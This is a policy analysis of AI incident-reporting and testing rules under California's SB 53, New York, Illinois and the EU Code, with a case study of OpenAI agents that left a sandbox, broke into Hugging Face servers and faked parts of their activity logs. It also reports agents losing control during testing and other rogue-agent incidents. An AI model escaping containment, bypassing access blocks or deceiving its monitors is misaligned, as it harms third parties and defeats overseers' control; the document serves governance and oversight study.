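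The early safety frameworks of the leading AI companies used "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms, to decide when to test models. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test models after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests after every doubling. All three companies have since rewritten these documents.

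Requiring a test only each time the computing used in training grows by a set multiple leaves long gaps late in a training run. If a run uses computing at a steady rate, going from a quarter of the total to the whole takes three-quarters of the run. Under a fourfold rule with no time limit between tests, almost all of that time could pass without a test. Under a twofold rule, the gap could be half the run.

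In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) proposed the opposite pattern, in which the intervals between tests shrink exponentially once a training run passes 10^22 operations. Training would stop automatically if a test found a discontinuity or suggested that the model would far surpass the best existing ones. If each interval were half the previous one, a developer would test a 100-day run on about days 50, 75, 88, 94 and 97.

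Testing more often late in training makes sense because, early on, the model is usually weaker than models that people already use and understand, so a test is unlikely to reveal a new danger. Once it overtakes them, nobody knows what to expect. But Hillebrandt's starting point for frequent tests is now far too low, since SB 53 covers only models trained with 10,000 times as much computation. It would be better to start them when a model approaches the performance of the best existing one. They should also cover the reinforcement learning that follows the main run, because that stage has produced much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics.

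Evaluators can test saved checkpoints without interrupting training. If a late checkpoint has a dangerous ability, they can test one from the middle of the run and then keep halving the range to find where the ability first appeared. With 64 checkpoints, this takes six tests, provided the model never lost the ability after gaining it. The main weakness is that an unfinished model may fail tests because it lacks fine-tuning, even though it already has most of the underlying ability.

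Companies that sign the EU Code should engage independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months after that for their most capable models. They can skip the outside evaluator for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". A four-month doubling time implies 2.8-fold growth in six months, but that figure compares the best models available at each date. A model already on the market may keep the same weights for six months, so repeat tests will mainly catch gains from further training, better tools and larger budgets. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company deploys or will deploy in the EU, so the six-month rule may never apply to a model built only for internal use. SB 53 sets no testing interval.

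### The cost of testing more often

An existing test is often cheap to run. Opus 5.5's attempts at the TasteVal tasks cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. Six attempts by the model at each of the eight tasks would cost about $13,500 and take at most five days if they all ran at once. Building a test can take much longer, as it did with AISI's Zero Energy range.

Each increase in testing frequency also saves less time than the last. Switching from yearly to half-yearly testing cuts the average lag by three months, while switching from monthly to weekly testing cuts it by less than two weeks. If it takes a month to run a test and report the result, a company that already tests monthly would gain more by speeding up the analysis.

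False alarms are another problem. If a weekly test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a company has about a 65% chance of at least one in a year. That is tolerable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but expensive if it automatically stops a training run. Hillebrandt suggested adjusting the statistics for the number of tests, though stricter criteria make a real change easier to miss.

A sensible compromise is to run lightweight automated tests on frequent checkpoints, and a full evaluation when the scores move unexpectedly and before wide internal use or release. This approach works only if the lightweight tests cover the skills that matter, which is the weakness Bova and colleagues identified.

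Evaluators can also try to keep each evaluation valid for longer by judging how much further development would be safe. METR did this for GPT-5, concluding that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to let AI automate AI research or copy itself beyond human control. When OpenAI later built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that the new model had improved in line with the trend and posed little additional risk. Such a judgement needs a safety margin for unexpected jumps, and it would not have held for a model as far ahead of its trend as GPT-6 Astra was.

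## Annual and quarterly reports

A developer learns more by testing its model more often, but officials learn the results only when somebody reports them. SB 53 sets several reporting deadlines, each for a different audience, and few of these audiences can do anything to stop a dangerous model.

### California's scheduled reports

The quarterly summaries that companies send to California's Office of Emergency Services come closest to an early warning, because they cover models that companies use internally and may never release. The summaries concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing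 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves companies a lot of discretion. They must summarise the assessments they make but don't have to make a new one each quarter, so a company that has assessed nothing since its last summary has nothing new to send. Companies can also change the schedule without the office's approval, as long as they inform the office in writing.

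The act prescribes no measurements either, so a summary need not contain the graded scores that could show an official a threshold approaching.

The office must protect the summaries from unauthorised access and show them only to staff with a specific need to know. The public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. The act expressly permits officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause does not mention the summaries. An official who read something alarming in a summary might therefore be unsure whether to send it to a federal cybersecurity agency. The act also gives the office no power to order a company to stop using a model.

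A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and update it where appropriate. This review covers the company's rules, not its models. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so anyone can see, for example, that it has raised a capability threshold. If the review leads to no change, the developer need not publish anything.

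From 1 January 2027, three state bodies will also report every year. The Office of Emergency Services will send the governor and the Legislature anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general will report on whistleblower complaints in the same form, and the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the act's definitions to keep them current with the technology.

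So few companies meet the act's thresholds that the office may have to remove most of the detail from the yearly incident report to keep them anonymous. The report also covers only events that qualify as critical safety incidents. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold, so the first yearly report may not mention it.

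### Outside auditors

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to determine whether the developer has complied with the state's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

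The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and does not have to judge whether the models are safe. Suppose the framework promises to test a model's hacking ability before wide internal use. The auditor can find out whether the company ran the test and responded to the result as promised, but does not have to repeat the test or decide whether it was hard enough. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass by following it. Still, an auditor with access to company records is much more likely than an official who reads only a summary to notice that a test never took place.

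California has no such requirement. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of auditors by 2029. Neither obliges a developer to hire an auditor (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

Under the voluntary White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. As of early December, neither deadline had passed. Because the auditors are due a month before the standards, they may have no common standard to work from at first.

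### What a company reports under its own policy

Some companies set a schedule for periodic reports in their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, provides for a risk report on each model it covers. OpenAI publishes details when it launches the model, usually in a system card. Every six months it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one in less than a month.

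OpenAI also promises to update a report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training or a serious incident could trigger an update. Such an update could come sooner than any of the scheduled reports, but the framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally, so a new capability in an unreleased model might not lead to an updated report.

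### One capability, several dates

Suppose a company sends its quarterly summary on 31 March 2028. The next day, a checkpoint that its staff already use becomes able to break into well-defended networks. The company discovers this in a test on 1 May and finishes a written assessment in time for its next summary on 30 June. It releases the model on 1 September, and an auditor delivers the Illinois report for 2028 on 31 March 2029. Nobody misuses the model during this time, and no incident occurs.

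| Who learns of it | When | Days after it appears | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 1 May, from its own test | 30 | Restrict the model or stop using it |
| State officials | 30 June, from the quarterly summary | 90 | Ask questions, but not halt the model |
| The public | 1 September, from the transparency report | 153 | Criticise the company or avoid the model |
| Illinois's auditor | By 31 March 2029, from company records | Up to 364 | Report any broken procedure |
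| California's governor and Legislature | Never, from the yearly incident report | None | Change the law |

The company detects the dangerous capability after 30 days, but the officials do not learn of it until day 90. For the 60 days in between, the company has no scheduled duty to tell them. If it finished its assessment a week late, the officials would not hear until 30 September, after the release. If it never released the model, the public would get no transparency report.

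With monthly summaries, officials could learn of the capability a month sooner if the company had finished its assessment by the end of May. They would still have no power under SB 53 to make the company restrict the model, so earlier notice would help only if the company chose to cooperate or if officials could use some other law.

California's attorney general can sue, but a dangerous capability is not in itself a violation of SB 53. When the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, it relied on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. A court can issue an injunction, but the response was slow. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit on 15 November, about four months after the attack.

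The suit also suggests that officials may know little even when they actively look for information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with mostly public material and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A good quarterly summary could have included a running count of such incidents, though SB 53 does not require one.

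California may eventually give officials more power. On 18 November the state published recommendations that would let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The recommendations would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment, under baseline standards that the state sets. In the hypothetical case, an outside tester might then find the capability before the company's summary was due, and officials could act if it amounted to an emergency. But the Legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law, and Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January.

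### Warning and learning

A scheduled report can warn officials in time to prevent harm, or it can build up knowledge for later rules. Officials cannot depend on any of these reports to warn them of a sudden capability. The quarterly summaries could warn them of a danger that takes a year or more to develop, if companies reported comparable measurements each time. The yearly reports are less frequent, and most do not describe what individual models can do.

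Annual and quarterly reports are more useful for building knowledge. Published frameworks let researchers compare how companies set their thresholds and track how those thresholds change. Illinois's audits should show how reliably companies follow their own procedures, which lawmakers need to know before they base more rules on those procedures. The Department of Technology's yearly review of the law's definitions serves this purpose directly, since outdated definitions could leave the most capable models outside the law.

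The quarterly summaries should be the best evidence, because they concern the newest models and come out most often, but the people who write the next law may never read them. Some of what the Office of Emergency Services learns could reach lawmakers indirectly. For example, the state consulted the office when it prepared the November recommendations. But the yearly report the office must send to the Legislature covers incidents, not the risk assessments.

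The Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues describes SB 53 as a first step and concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state could also give the Legislature an anonymised yearly report on the internal-use summaries. This would make the summaries more useful for writing later rules without exposing company secrets, although anonymity would be hard to preserve with so few companies.

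### The Midas Project's complaint

Both jobs depend on companies producing the assessments they have promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its framework in May with three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

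OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not include an assessment of loss of control, the danger the summer's incidents had made most prominent.

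The wording of the newer framework partly supports OpenAI. It commits the company to using risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement. But OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. The transparency report that SB 53 requires at release must summarise any such assessment made under the framework and its results.

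OpenAI published some relevant evidence in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which reported that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as circumventing controls. But a comparison with an earlier model does not establish how likely Astra is to escape control or how much harm it could do. The Midas Project therefore seems to have a stronger case about the missing loss-of-control assessment than about the missing tiers.

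OpenAI and the Midas Project had already disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected the group's reading of its Preparedness Framework but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for high cyber risk only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

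The September complaint had no publicly known outcome by early December. The disputed assessments were due when OpenAI released each model, not on a calendar date. Outsiders would find it even harder to notice a missing quarterly summary. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system cards because both are public, but if a company sent California a late or nearly empty summary, probably only the company and a few state officials would know.

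## What counts as an incident and when it must be reported

Officials could learn of a danger from an incident report within days, long before the next quarterly summary. Whether they do depends on which events legally count as incidents and how soon the company notices them.

### From a capability to an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus in AI policy, as of July 2025, on what counts as an incident. Its working definition includes both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Others use the word only for events that caused harm.

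If a company's model can break into well-defended networks, it has that capability even when nobody is running it. A hazard is a situation in which the capability could cause harm, such as running the model on a computer with an internet connection. Staff can create a hazard without realizing it. If they test the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and it has a hole nobody knows about, they will think they are only measuring a capability.

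Now suppose the model finds the hole and starts to probe it, but the run reaches its token limit. This is more than a hazard because something has happened. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". But nobody knows what the model would have done with more tokens. An engineer who thinks it would have stopped might record a faulty sandbox but not a near miss.

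Suppose instead that the model escapes, reads some files on another company's server and changes nothing. The server's owner would probably call that a harmful incident, but under a definition that requires injury or huge losses, it is only a near miss. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed on a real government website are a similar case, since the department processed none of them.

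### California's four categories

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four:

1. Somebody accesses, modifies or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
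4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if the manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Three of the four categories, all except deception, require harm. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how legislators weakened the bill, says those three require injury or death. That is slightly too strong, because more than $1 billion in property damage can also count as a catastrophe.

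Under these definitions, if a thief copied all of a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. According to the Public Press, the final version of the bill dropped a duty to report thefts that caused no physical harm. If a model escaped its developer's control and stole $900 million, the theft would also fall below the threshold for reporting, unless the model had deceived its developer or caused an injury, which could be as minor as a broken wrist.

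An incident can fall under the deception category even if no one is harmed. For example, a developer might have to report a model that edited its own activity logs during internal use to hide that it had copied itself to another machine. But the model must deceive the developer, so tricking another company's security staff is not enough, and neither is escaping through a security gap without hiding anything.

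The exception for evaluations is narrow and covers tests designed to elicit deception. If testers set a trap to find out whether a model will lie to them, and it lies, they don't have to report it. This is sensible, because otherwise every good test for deception would produce incident reports. But a test of hacking skill isn't designed to elicit deception, so on the most natural reading, a model's tampering with its developer's monitoring during such a test could still fall into the category.

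The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is probably the hardest to meet. The act does not specify a baseline or a way to measure the increase, and the developer makes the first judgement. A developer that catches a model in one lie about its code learns little about the chance of 50 deaths. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to predict harm on the scale the act requires. A company deciding whether to report has much the same problem, and it has an incentive not to report when in doubt.

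Incident reporting can therefore work before harm occurs, even under SB 53. A deceptive model can trigger a report before anyone outside the company has used it. The law's section on reporting, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the state's form to ask whether the incident involved internal use.

But the claim is mostly right about this law. The deception category depends on how a model behaves, not on what it can do. If a developer learns from an ordinary test that its model has become able to design a dangerous pathogen, no reportable incident has occurred. After the attack on Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena (2026) called for better information-sharing requirements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the act, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California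 after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

### Broader definitions in New York and Europe

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report "safety incidents". These included actual critical harm, but also events such as the theft or escape of model weights or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that version, a developer might have had to report the $900 million theft, and perhaps the stolen weights too.

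The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the amendments replaced the "critical harm" standard with California's "catastrophic risk". The final act has essentially the same categories of critical safety incident as California's law. So does Illinois's law, as worded in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026).

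The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. The definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The harm can be indirect, and it can be far smaller than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

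The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. A company that signed the Code would have to report some thefts that California's law does not cover. Developers do not have to report near misses separately. They include data about near misses only if it helps to explain a serious incident that has already happened.

### The deadlines

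*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, sets out New York's final deadlines. According to METR's comparison, Illinois's deadlines are equally short.

| Rules | Event | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| California | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |
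| New York and Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | knows enough to reasonably believe it occurred |
| New York and Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
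| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover every emergency. Suppose a developer has lost control of a model that is now interfering with a hospital's computers. If nobody has been hurt yet and the model has not deceived its developer, the rule does not yet apply. Other laws may require the company to warn the hospital, but the AI acts do not. When the rule applies, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

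When the clock starts can matter more than how long the deadline is. Suppose an engineer finds suspicious logs on a Monday. By Thursday the team has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident occurred, and an internal investigation confirms it 17 days later. In New York the report is due that Sunday, six days after the engineer found the logs. SB 53 does not define "discovering". If the company can argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, its report is due 35 days after the engineer found the logs. New York officials would learn of the incident 29 days earlier, although the two deadlines differ by only 12 days.

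New York's reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred or reasonably believes that one did, so a company with a reasonable belief cannot wait for its investigation to finish. The EU Code also covers cases where a company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the event. But the EU reporting period does not start until the company connects the attack to its own model, which can happen some time after it learns of the attack.

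A short deadline means the first report will contain more guesses. The Code therefore lets companies leave gaps in their initial report, but requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Companies must then submit a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the resolution. California requires only the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

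Every frontier developer in California must report incidents, but the act's penalty of up to $1 million for not reporting applies only to large developers, according to METR. In New York, the penalty can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

### Which stages of a model's life the rules cover

SB 53's incident reporting rules also apply to unreleased models, but they may not cover checkpoints from the first weeks of training. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, a threshold an early checkpoint may not have reached. This gap closes as training continues, and later checkpoints are more likely to be dangerous anyway.

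Signatories to the EU Code promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but MLex (2026) reports that the AI Act itself exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Real-world testing is not exempt, but it is unclear whether the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

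California's rules therefore cover more stages of a model's development and use than the EU's, but fewer kinds of event. A developer might not have to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights under either set of rules. California would not require a report until somebody was injured, and the EU's exemption might apply because the model had never been on the market.

### An event found after 50 days

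Suppose an agent breaks into another company's network on day 0, and the agent's developer finds out on day 50. If the event is reportable everywhere and the developer recognises this at once, New York and Illinois would receive the report by day 53, the EU by day 55 and California by day 65.

If the developer finds the break-in on day 50, California would receive the report 12 days sooner by adopting New York's deadline, but even an instant deadline would not produce a report before day 50. If better monitoring let the developer find the break-in on day 5, California would receive the report by day 20 under its present deadline, 33 days before New York would receive a report of a break-in found on day 50.

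A lag of 50 days is realistic, since Anthropic took at least that long to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. Shortening California's deadline wouldn't reduce the time before detection, which is the longest part of the delay. It would still be worthwhile, because the 12 days saved can matter if the agent is active in other networks or its method works against other victims.

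All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company that hardly monitors its agents may never face one. Closer monitoring would uncover more incidents and trigger more deadlines, which gives companies a reason to monitor less. US health privacy rules address a similar problem by treating a data breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. AI laws could use the same test to make poor monitoring legally risky, though officials could enforce it only after learning of the incident.

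The EU Code addresses detection more directly. It requires companies to look for signs of serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and other companies to report problems. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants companies to keep records continuously because the evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of an incident.

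California lets members of the public report incidents directly to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outside victim may well notice an attack first, so the office should treat public reports as a serious source of warning.

### What aviation learned from near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

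The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report hazards and near misses confidentially. It has collected more than two million reports, with roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airline regulator, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days to NASA, which is not a regulator of airlines. The waiver gives people a good reason to report their own mistakes, including ones that nobody else would have noticed. It does not cover accidents or crimes.

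The San Francisco Public Press found that federal law protects any aviation employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard before harm occurs, and concluded that SB 53 protects AI workers only afterwards. METR's summary suggests that this conclusion goes too far. SB 53 protects staff responsible for risk if they reasonably believe that their employer's actions pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. But most staff lack this protection, and it does not cover smaller hazards like those in most aviation reports.

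Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than serious accidents, which makes a change in their rate easier to detect. Suppose a company averages 20 near misses a quarter and the underlying rate doubles. The next quarter's count would be around 40, far more than chance would normally produce at the old rate. If serious accidents happen once every two years on average and that rate doubles, the chance of a quarter without an accident falls only from 88% to 78%, so officials would probably not notice the change.

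AI companies may have enough near misses for this to work. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But companies would have to record such events automatically. NASA warns that its own counts cannot be used to tell how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. Companies would also have to report how much their agents ran, since near misses could double just because use doubled.

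Aviation has clearer measures than AI of how close an event came to disaster. The FAA counts a near midair collision when aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, or when a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. There is no comparable way to measure how close a model that edits a log came to causing a catastrophe. A pilot also usually notices a near miss, whereas an agent may work unobserved and may hide what it did. AI companies would therefore need to search logs to find many near misses, and other models would do most of the reading.

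AI models change faster than aircraft, which further weakens the comparison with aviation. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson about a faulty part stays useful. A frontier model may have a successor within months, and that successor may fail differently. Lessons about sandboxes, passwords and monitoring software should last longer, because developers can keep using the same systems when they change models. These are also the lessons most worth sharing between companies, like the warning that United kept to itself.

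Aviation's confidentiality would be harder to copy for AI. Pilots give NASA their names, but after its analysts remove them, a report could have come from any of tens of thousands of people. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a useful description of an escape might identify the company even without its name. The expert report that Newsom commissioned suggested a public registry of AI incidents like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. A confidential channel for near misses, by contrast, would probably have to rely more on relief from penalties than on removing names. White House officials suggested such relief for cybersecurity incidents in November. If California offered it too, the state should require prompt reporting, as aviation does, and exclude companies that had avoided looking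 for problems.

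## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody was hurt. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

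The case is a good test of the rules because the dates are known in unusual detail. OpenAI published them on 26 August in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and in a longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The timeline includes several near misses, so readers can also work out what a duty to report near misses would have changed.

### The dates

| Date | Event |
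|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent tries to get around a block on internet access and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident |
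| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

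OpenAI detected the suspicious activity eight days after the intrusion began, linked it to the intrusion after nine and told the public after ten. By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, before it knew its own models were responsible.

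The lag is much longer when measured from the first loss of control instead of the break-in. Fifty-five days passed between the internal team's observation in late May and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. The observation came 46 days before the intrusion, the June alert came 14 days before it, and the evaluations restarted only four days before it.

### What the reporting rules required

If OpenAI sends California its summaries of internal risk at the end of each calendar quarter, one was due on 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion began, and the next on 30 September, 81 days after. The timing of the June summary was lucky, but it would probably have contained no warning, because OpenAI's staff had decided three days earlier that the evaluation could continue.

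The duty to report incidents did not help either. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the act did not cover the intrusion: it applies only to incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Both reasons are slightly overstated, because the act's deception category requires no harm, and the exclusion is for tests of deception, while OpenAI was testing hacking. The agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's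 account of an outside review.

California's conclusion is easier to defend on the ground that an agent faking a log to cheat on a test may not meet the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the same wording, a stricter official could have argued the opposite, since the agents were hiding actions that led to an attack on another company.

If the duty had applied, the 15 days would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the link, and ended on 4 August, two weeks after the public knew. New York's 72-hour deadline, which takes effect in 2027, would have fallen on 23 July, and the EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches on 25 July. All three deadlines are later than OpenAI's public statement.

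OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. It is less clear whether the company had to. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI had not done so with the main model involved, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, played a smaller part in the intrusion, which gives the EU a stronger claim than if only an unreleased model had been responsible.

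### If near misses had counted

A reporting rule could have produced a warning before the intrusion only if one of the earlier events had triggered it. The table applies the American deadlines to each of those events, assuming, generously, that OpenAI recognised the event as reportable the day it happened.

| Event that starts the period | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
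| Internal team notices internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Staff trace the alert to an evaluation, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

Under a 72-hour rule, a report on any of the three warning events would have reached officials before 11 July, whereas under a 15-day rule only a report on the May observation would have. The length of the deadline matters much more for near misses than for completed attacks, because a report on a near miss can still arrive in time to prevent harm.

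It is harder to say what officials would have learned, but a report on 8 July would probably have described a compromised internal software service that OpenAI had taken offline, rebuilt and secured. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the agents' unauthorised message exchange or understand its significance. Their report would therefore have left out the exchange or its significance. Officials could have asked why the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, but they could not have stopped the evaluation while they waited for an answer.

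The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October suits these events better, because it counts a significant breach of the operator's controls as an incident regardless of how close it came to harming anyone. The internet access on 26 May would plausibly have qualified. A developer following the guidance would also have had to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume.

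### Release gates and if-then rules

A release gate would not have applied to the main model, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. The gate might even have added to the danger. OpenAI runs these evaluations partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before deployment, and it switches some safeguards off to measure the model's full ability. A law that requires more testing before release will produce more of these runs, so it also needs rules about how companies contain them.

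An if-then rule could have applied much earlier if it had covered training and internal tests. Its tripwire could have been a capability, such as a certain level of hacking skill. Once a model reached that level, the company would have had to monitor all the model's runs that used tools. OpenAI has since adopted nearly this rule for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, requiring automated monitoring of their written reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that use tools.

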